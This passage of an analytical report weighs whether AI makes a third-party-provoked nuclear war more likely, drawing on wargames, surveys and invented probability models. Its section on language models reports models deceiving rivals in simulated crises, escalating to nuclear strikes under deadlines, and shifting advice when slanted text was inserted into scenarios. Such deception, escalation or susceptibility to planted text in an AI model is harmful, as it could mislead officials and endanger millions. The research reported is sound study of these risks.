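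In a catalytic war, this speed would matter most after the deception had worked, because automated forces might expand the fighting before the deceived leaders discovered their mistake. But RAND called the study exploratory, and its summary doesn't mention a hidden third party or a comparison game without autonomous systems. The game shows that fast machines could contribute to escalation, but it doesn't measure how much they add to the risk.

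### Threats from an automated nuclear system

Wargames take hours and need many players. Survey experiments are quicker, because each participant reads a short scenario and answers questions about it. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) used this method to test whether a state could make its nuclear threats more convincing by letting a machine carry them out.

The scenario takes place in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO attacks his forces in Estonia with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, AI will launch a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed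 Putin's order.

Schwartz and Horowitz gave the scenario to two samples of the British public and to 117 members of Parliament. Each member of the public read one version, while each MP read both. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the one Putin controlled.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
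|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems likelier to carry out the threat | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Less support for defying the threat | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by 9 percentage points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems likelier | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, even though it didn't make the threat seem more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control. They may also have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. Overall, the results suggest that automation could give a state some advantage in a crisis, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

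This advantage matters for catalytic war because it might tempt a government to build a system that a third party could trigger by deceiving only its sensors. But the participants were deciding whether to defy Russia, so their answers are weak evidence of how easily anyone could deceive the system.

The MPs did not see automation as more likely to cause an accident. This is also worrying, because fear of accidents is one of the main reasons for a government to reject an automated launch system, and officials elsewhere might be equally unconcerned.

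There is less experimental evidence on attacks of uncertain origin. In the 2024 experiment on cyberattacks and public opinion, doubt about the culprit reduced support for retaliation, but a catalytic attacker wants the victim to confidently blame the wrong culprit. To study this kind of deception, researchers would have to give participants misleading evidence and see whether they question it.

### Players know that nobody will die

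A common objection to all these experiments is that the participants know nobody will die, so they may take risks that a real leader would not. If so, Schneider and colleagues' finding that few teams used nuclear weapons is reassuring, because real leaders should be even more reluctant to use them.

But the lack of danger also removes fear, which a catalytic attacker would try to create. A team in a classroom can calmly decide that a damaged command system is a reason to wait, but its members might decide differently if they thought their families had half an hour to live. So the caution of teams with a vulnerability is less reassuring than the general reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

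The usual reply is that comparing groups can be informative even if everyone behaves unrealistically. Suppose players are ten times as likely as real leaders to use nuclear weapons. If 20% of teams with an exploit and 5% of teams without one use nuclear weapons, the figures for real leaders would be 2% and 0.5%. The game would greatly exaggerate the danger but correctly show that the exploit makes nuclear use four times as likely.

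This reply works only if the unreal stakes affect both groups in roughly the same way, which may not have been true in Schneider and colleagues' game. Players might use an exploit because it is the most interesting thing in their briefing, while a real leader would worry more about it failing. Some players had also signed up in response to advertisements about new technology and crises. The game is therefore fairly good evidence that an exploit can make people more aggressive, but weak evidence about how much.

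Wargames may hold people's attention better than surveys do. When Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their game with an identical survey, 97.5% of the wargame participants answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of those who took the survey. Goldblum and co-authors also compared results from SIGNAL, an experimental wargame, with a survey based on its scenarios. Such comparisons can show when a result depends on the method, but neither method reproduces the fear of a real attack.

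### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have also had large language models make the decisions in simulated crises. They can run the same crisis thousands of times with a model, but no group of officials would agree to that many runs. The results are evidence of what an AI adviser might recommend but not of what a human leader would decide.

In a 2024 study, Rivera and others had AI models lead fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Lamparth and others, also in 2024, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts.

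Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models often tried to deceive each other. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever gave in or withdrew. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but happened. Deadlines also made a large difference. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne writes that one model seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing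 to launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline meant it was about to lose.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used many more questions but no continuing game. Benjamin Jensen also co-wrote the CSIS report. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied details such as which country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 responses.

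In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for the model ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Almost all of these recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses. The models look more restrained here than in Payne's games, possibly because they answered a single question and were not trying to win. The two studies also tested mostly different models.

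The benchmark's most important result for the use of AI as an adviser is that the models often changed their answers. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once might not realise that the model could give different advice if asked again, and one who wanted a particular answer could keep asking until the model gave it.

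The models' advice also depended on the country. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that countries have different nuclear policies, so the difference isn't necessarily bias. But if an official used the same models to predict North Korea's behaviour, the predictions might make a forged North Korean threat look more believable. The benchmark did not test such predictions.

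An outsider might also influence a model through the text it reads. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. When the added sentences were about a strategic strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by about 4 to 8 percentage points. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) found larger effects when an older model, GPT-4o mini, rated its willingness to invade another country from 0 to 100. High public support for the war raised the average score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory by about 23. Propaganda that made a public look eager for war might therefore affect a model's advice as well as the leader's judgement. Chupilkin did not include a nuclear option.

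These results do not show that a model would persuade a government to retaliate for an attack by a third party. The benchmark's multiple-choice format had no option to request more information or contact the rival privately, which are probably the best responses to suspicious evidence. Payne's game allowed diplomacy, but it was competitive and had a winner.

Results from AI models can't stand in for human decisions, because a model won't die in the war or have to justify its choice to voters. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same questions, so their percentages can't show whether people would be more or less cautious than the models. Payne thinks simulations with AI are useful only if researchers check them against what is already known about human reasoning. Models also change quickly, so even a reliable result for one version may not apply to the next.

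### A wargame with a hidden third party

None of these studies tested whether AI helps a hidden third party start a war between two nuclear rivals. A wargame could test part of this claim.

Each team would play the government of B during a border crisis with C. In half of the games, B's air-defence radar would fail and investigators would find code resembling C's, which a third party had planted. The other games would have the same crisis without this attack. The organisers would also give some teams separate reports from each sensor and agency, and give others a single AI-produced assessment based on the same reports.

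The organisers would need a few extra games in which C really did attack the radar. Otherwise, players might hear about the trick from earlier teams and learn to distrust all evidence against C, which no real government could safely do.

Each team would estimate several times how likely it was that C was responsible, then decide whether to wait, contact C, or use conventional or nuclear weapons. This would show at which step the process stopped. If most teams blamed C but waited for more evidence, it would be easy to make them believe C was responsible but much harder to provoke a military response.

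Comparing games with and without the planted code would show how much the third party added to the risk. Comparing that increase with and without the AI assessment would show AI's contribution. Suppose the deception raised the share of teams that attacked C from 10% to 20% when they saw separate reports, and from 10% to 35% when they saw the AI assessment. The AI would then have added 15 percentage points to the effect of the deception.

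Parts of this design already exist. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* varied the structure of an early-warning network to test its effect on nuclear stability. Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told the change was an accident. The other model was therefore in a similar position to a government attacked by a hijacked drone. If an intruder made these changes deliberately, they would be catalytic attacks.

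Organisers of a wargame on catalytic war would have to put more work into the political evidence than into the details of combat. Heath (2023) warns in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* against using games designed to simulate combat to answer questions about deterrence and escalation, because the two subjects require different information. Players would need to know what the third party had recently said, how reliable its past denials had been and what it would gain from an attack. The game could not show whether a real third party would attempt the deception or succeed, because the organisers would stage it themselves.

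It would also need about 138 teams with separate reports and 138 with the AI assessment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% in the share of teams that attacked C. That is more than twice as many teams as Schneider and colleagues had, and it doesn't include the games without a deception. Detecting a change in belief would take fewer teams, about 64 of each kind if the AI assessment shifted teams' average estimate of C's guilt by half a standard deviation.

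## Whether AI adds more than a marginal risk

Most sceptics accept that a third party could in principle start a nuclear war. They doubt that AI makes such a war much more likely, because wars depend on political choices, few outsiders would want a nuclear war, and governments usually check alarming reports before acting on them. AI can also help with these checks.

### Is technology a cause of escalation or a tool?

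In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined three Cold War cases and largely rejected the idea that new technology drives escalation that would not otherwise happen. Talmadge calls technology an "intervening variable", sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. On this view, leaders first decide for political reasons to escalate, and may then look for weapons that let them do it.

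One of the cases is MC 48, NATO's 1954 strategy of massive nuclear retaliation. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a review of Talmadge's article, explains that the technology needed to carry out this threat was still rudimentary when NATO made it. By the time the technology was adequate, policymakers were becoming more cautious. If technology had been driving the escalation, the threats should have increased as the technology improved.

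The review finds a similar pattern in South Asia. Pakistan began the Kargil conflict in 1999, soon after it and India had tested nuclear weapons, but it used an old military plan and had wanted international attention for Kashmir long before the tests. In 2019, India bombed Pakistan without the advanced Rafale fighter, and India's prime minister later lamented not having it.

But South Asian Voices also argues that technology may matter more between India and Pakistan than it did in the Cold War. The two countries are neighbours, and the weaker one has more reason to fear that a new weapon would let its rival gain by striking first. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), a case study of the war in Ukraine, offers another possible reply. It argues that emerging technologies made Russia overconfident. If a new weapon convinces leaders that they can win easily, it affects the political decision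 that Talmadge puts first.

Talmadge's argument is probably weaker for third parties than for the rival states. A state that wants to fight can usually do so with the weapons it has, but a small group that wants to deceive two governments may depend on cheap new tools. Still, the gunmen who attacked Pahalgam in 2025 did not need new technology to set off fighting between India and Pakistan.

Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that the effect of technology on nuclear stability depends on geopolitics, and expects stability to improve if the United States and its allies adopt the new technologies. Chinese analysts who fear that adoption offer the best reply. American AI that could find China's missiles might reassure Washington but make Beijing easier to provoke, and a third party may need only one nervous government to start a war between the two.

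### Motives and the fear of discovery

The oldest objection, which Hayes shares, is that a state plotting a catalytic war would risk destruction if its victims found out. Lindsay also doubts that a third party would have much to gain.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this objection is. Suppose state A wants states B and C to fight, and each attempt has a 0.4% chance of starting a fight and a 30% chance of exposing A. The attempt is worthwhile only if the fight would benefit A more than 75 times as much as discovery would harm it (30 ÷ 0.4). If AI raised the chance of success to 1.6% and halved the chance of discovery, that threshold would fall to about nine times (15 ÷ 1.6). A's odds would be much better, but the attempt would still be a very bad risk if discovery could lead to nuclear retaliation.

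Johnson replies that some terrorist groups may not care about being destroyed. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue more broadly that emerging technologies, and their spread to new actors, call strategic stability into question. The idea of strategic stability assumes rational rivals who deter each other, and an outsider with nothing to lose may not fit it.

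Perhaps few groups have both the ability and the desire to start a nuclear war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy. They could lose that support by committing catastrophic violence. An isolated cult is freer to attempt such violence but usually has fewer people to prepare a complicated deception. AI could make this shortage of people matter less by letting a small group do work that once required a large organisation.

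Fear of discovery is a strong reason to doubt that a state would plot a nuclear war, but a much weaker reason to dismiss other third parties. Militants seeking a limited clash or a gang seeking a ransom could start a nuclear war without meaning to. An AI agent acting on nobody's orders may not respond to threats of punishment at all.

### Whether leaders would check

Horowitz and colleagues write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation, and that nuclear-armed states have spent vast resources on reducing the risk of unintentional escalation. They also cite a 1995 article by Dan Reiter, who argued that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. Pakistan's restraint after India accidentally fired a missile into its territory in 2022 fits this record.

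Researchers can also learn from a large number of false alarms. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious ones in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. None led to a nuclear attack. If each alarm carried the same independent risk of causing one, that risk was probably below about 1 in 400, since a higher risk would have made the chance of at least one attack over the period about 95% or more.

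The limit of 1 in 400 does not apply to an alarm forged to coincide with a severe crisis, because it covers only accidental alarms, most of which probably occurred outside such a crisis.

Automation could also remove some of the checks. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the exercise data of November 1979 for a real attack. Realistic exercise data looks like what sensors would report in a war, so recognising the mistake requires someone who can look beyond the data. But the result would depend on where the AI got its information, because the sensors had detected nothing in 1979 and an AI that received their reports directly might have noticed the contradiction.

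### AI on the defenders' side

Lin, a Stanford researcher who also co-wrote the roundtable essay, thinks the debate about AI and nuclear weapons is too one-sided. In February 2025, Lin used an AI chatbot to search for recent work on the subject and found that most of it was negative. Lin considers these worries reasonable but says they cover only a small part of what analysts should discuss.

Besides improving early warning, AI could help expose disloyal or compromised staff. The US military continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs such as criminal conduct or financial problems. According to Herbert Lin, AI could flag worrying information for humans to review and help confirm people's identities from the way they walk. This would make it harder for a third party to carry out a plan that relied on an insider, as many attacks on nuclear facilities have done.

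Support for some use of AI is fairly broad. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, many experts who warn that AI could be destabilising also see ways it could help. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good, but wants the American military to use language models to study how a crisis might escalate. The models' inconsistent answers are less of a problem there, because analysts can examine several possible paths without following any of them.

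Lin also suggests signs that a use of AI is less risky, such as minor consequences for mistakes, time for people to review the output, and a known right answer to compare it with. Staff vetting does fairly well on the second test, because investigators can spend days on a flagged case. Judging a missile warning fails all three. The defensive benefits are therefore most convincing well before a crisis and least certain during a forged attack.

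Horowitz adds that AI's effect on nuclear stability may change direction over time. People may trust a new system too much at first, then too little after it has improved. Too much trust would help someone who had corrupted the system, and too little could lead officers to ignore it when it correctly identified a forgery.

Slow adoption could also limit the danger. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought that cautious governments were unlikely to be early users of machine learning in nuclear operations. RAND's Complacents also doubted that AI would change much. But states that fear losing their missiles may accept riskier automation, so adoption could be slow overall and still be fastest in the states that are easiest to provoke.

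### Multiplying the five links

Multiplying the probabilities in the table shows why the two sides can disagree about whether the added risk is large. All the numbers are invented, and each probability assumes that the earlier links have occurred.

| Link | Ordinary year, without AI | Ordinary year, with AI | Attempt during a crisis, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1 a year | 1 a year | 1 |
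| Execution | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Belief | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Military response | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Nuclear use | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Risk of catalytic nuclear war | 4 in 100,000 | 16 in 100,000 | 240 in 100,000 |

In an ordinary year without AI, the risk is 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 4 in 100,000. If AI doubles both the chance of execution and the chance of belief, the risk rises to 16 in 100,000. Someone who studies catalytic war could fairly say AI has made it four times as likely.

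If the total risk of nuclear war from all causes were 1% a year, or 1,000 in 100,000, the 12 in 100,000 that AI adds would raise it by 1.2%. A sceptic could fairly call this marginal. The two sides can agree on every number and still seem to disagree, because the sceptic is describing the growth of the total risk and the other side the growth of the catalytic risk.

The result also depends on the total risk assumed. If that were 0.1%, the lowest estimate Hayes reports, the same 12 in 100,000 would raise it by 12%.

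A marginal increase can still be worth preventing. If a nuclear war killed 100 million people, an extra annual risk of 12 in 100,000 would mean 12,000 expected deaths a year. Whether this risk deserves more money than other nuclear dangers depends on how cheaply governments could reduce each one.

### What a crisis changes

In a crisis, the last three links all become more likely at once. In the example, this raises the chance that each attempt causes nuclear war to 240 in 100,000, sixty times the chance in an ordinary year, without any contribution from AI.

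AI can't double the chance of belief in this case, because that chance is already 0.6. If AI raises it to 0.8 and doubles the chance of execution to 0.4, the risk is 640 in 100,000 per attempt. That is less than three times the risk without AI, whereas AI quadrupled the risk in the ordinary year. But AI adds 400 in 100,000 per attempt here, compared with only 12 in the ordinary year.

AI's contribution could be harder to dismiss if the third party waits for a suitable crisis before acting. If such a crisis occurs once every five years, the average annual risk would be 48 in 100,000 without AI and 128 in 100,000 with it. The difference of 80 in 100,000 is 8% of an assumed total annual risk of 1%. The third party would need to have its operation ready whenever a crisis begins, which may be difficult if the preparations take years.

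Estimating the probability of each link for an average attempt and then multiplying misses this effect. Suppose that, without AI, one attempt in ten occurs during a crisis and the rest at ordinary times. The average risk per attempt is 27.6 in 100,000. Multiplying the average probabilities gives only 8.7 in 100,000, because it ignores that belief, response and nuclear use all become more likely during a crisis.

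A crisis could also make leaders more careful. They might question convenient evidence or use a hotline they would otherwise ignore. The example depends on fear and haste outweighing this caution, which may not happen.

### Which link matters most

Doubling the value of any one link doubles the result, so the link with the most uncertain value matters most. The next table starts with the ordinary year without AI and changes one link at a time. The ranges are also invented, but are wider where the evidence is weaker.

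| Link | Original value | Possible range | Annual risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 0.01 to 2 | 0.04 to 8 |
| Execution | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 10 |
| Belief | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 1 to 10 |
| Military response | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 16 |
| Nuclear use | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 40 |

The answer depends most on how often someone tries to provoke such a war. Nobody knows whether a serious attempt occurs every year or once a century, and that difference changes the estimated risk a hundredfold. The step to nuclear use is the next most uncertain, and it could raise the estimate the most. Most of the evidence about AI concerns whether an attempt can be carried out and believed, so better experiments with deepfakes or hacking tools would not reduce the largest uncertainty.

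AI could also increase the number of attempts by making them easier. If it led to ten attempts a year and also doubled the chances of successful execution and of belief, the risk would rise by 156 to 160 in 100,000, increasing the assumed total risk by almost 16%. The sceptics' case therefore relies heavily on the claim that few people would try.

South Asia provides a rough check on these numbers. The first four links in the ordinary-year example would cause a military clash only once in 250 years. If militants acted on their own in 2019 and 2025, third parties have caused two rounds of air strikes between India and Pakistan in the 28 years since both tested nuclear weapons. If each round had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear use, the average annual risk was about 70 in 100,000, almost six times what AI adds in an ordinary year. It is therefore consistent to believe that third parties pose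 a serious risk and to doubt that AI adds much to it.

### From smaller wars to great-power war

Kempkey and colleagues (August 2026) use a similar method to study how smaller conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and fighting that involves armed groups, could lead to war between great powers. They ask whether such conflicts are much less important than great-power conflict as a source of catastrophe, or whether the two are within a factor of ten in importance.

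Their model of direct escalation multiplies four things:

1. how often smaller conflicts occur
2. how often great powers join them on opposing sides
3. how often this creates pressure for a direct clash
4. how often attempts to calm the situation fail.

They call the result the probability of great-power war given a smaller conflict, but it includes the number of smaller conflicts, so it is closer to an expected number of great-power wars over a period.

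A second model covers indirect effects, such as damaged trust or an arms race. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, then by an "instability effect", which is 1 if smaller conflicts make no difference and higher if they make great-power war more likely.

Kempkey and colleagues use historical cases and earlier research to judge whether AI would increase each part of the risk. They don't put numbers into either model, and they express their confidence in words based on a scale used by British intelligence.

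| What AI might change | Judgement as AI advances |
|---|---|
| Great powers join smaller conflicts on opposing sides more often | Likely |
| Their involvement leads to direct confrontation more often | Likely |
| Efforts to calm these conflicts become less effective | Somewhat likely |
| Disinformation and changing alliances cause more instability | Likely |
| Testing AI weapons in smaller wars causes more instability | Somewhat likely |

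Their judgements for the near term are generally one step lower. Overall, they think proxy conflicts are "somewhat likely" to increase the chance of great-power war, though perhaps only slightly.

The paper uses words such as "likely" to describe confidence in the direction of a change, not its size, so a "likely" increase could be tiny. Its judgements also assume that smaller states and armed groups will gain access to sufficiently capable AI. Because it doesn't model how the pathways interact, it may underestimate dangers that reinforce each other or count a shared cause twice.

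These doubts weaken their main conclusion. They call the view that smaller conflicts matter much less "poorly supported", but their evidence is about the direction of effects, not their size. They acknowledge that they haven't estimated the ratio between the two risks. A sceptic could accept every judgement in the table and still think AI adds very little risk.

The Cold War is the hardest evidence for Kempkey and colleagues to explain, because dozens of proxy conflicts led to no direct war between the superpowers. They argue that the danger was high but that governments managed it, helped by communication channels and by having hours to make decisions. They worry that AI could weaken these safeguards. A sceptic could say that the danger was lower than it looked.

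How much AI matters depends on which of these explanations is right. If governments calm 98% of dangerous confrontations, a fall to 96% doubles the number that get out of control. If they calm 50%, a fall to 48% increases the number by only 4%. The same reasoning applies to false alarms. The better officers are at catching them now, the more a small decline in their accuracy would multiply the risk, even if the risk remained low.

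The results for great-power war don't apply directly to catalytic nuclear war. Great powers can join a smaller conflict openly, without anyone deceiving them, and their war need not become nuclear. Kempkey and colleagues also treat a conflict between India and Pakistan as a smaller one that could draw in China and the United States. In their model, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would therefore be a possible cause of great-power war, whereas in this report it is one of the outcomes that matter.

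Their separate model of catastrophic terrorism is closer to the first two links, because it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the amount of harm. They expect skills learned in war zones to make attacks more successful but not more frequent, since better skills don't create a motive. They think AI help with planning will probably make attacks both more frequent and more successful. They report that several plots in 2025 used AI, but that there is little evidence so far that it improved the results.

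Some researchers expect practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and placing a weapon, to limit how much AI can help terrorists. A forged video or a cyberattack avoids many of these obstacles, so AI might help someone trying to trigger a catalytic war more than it helps someone building a bomb. The attacker would still depend on how a government reacts.
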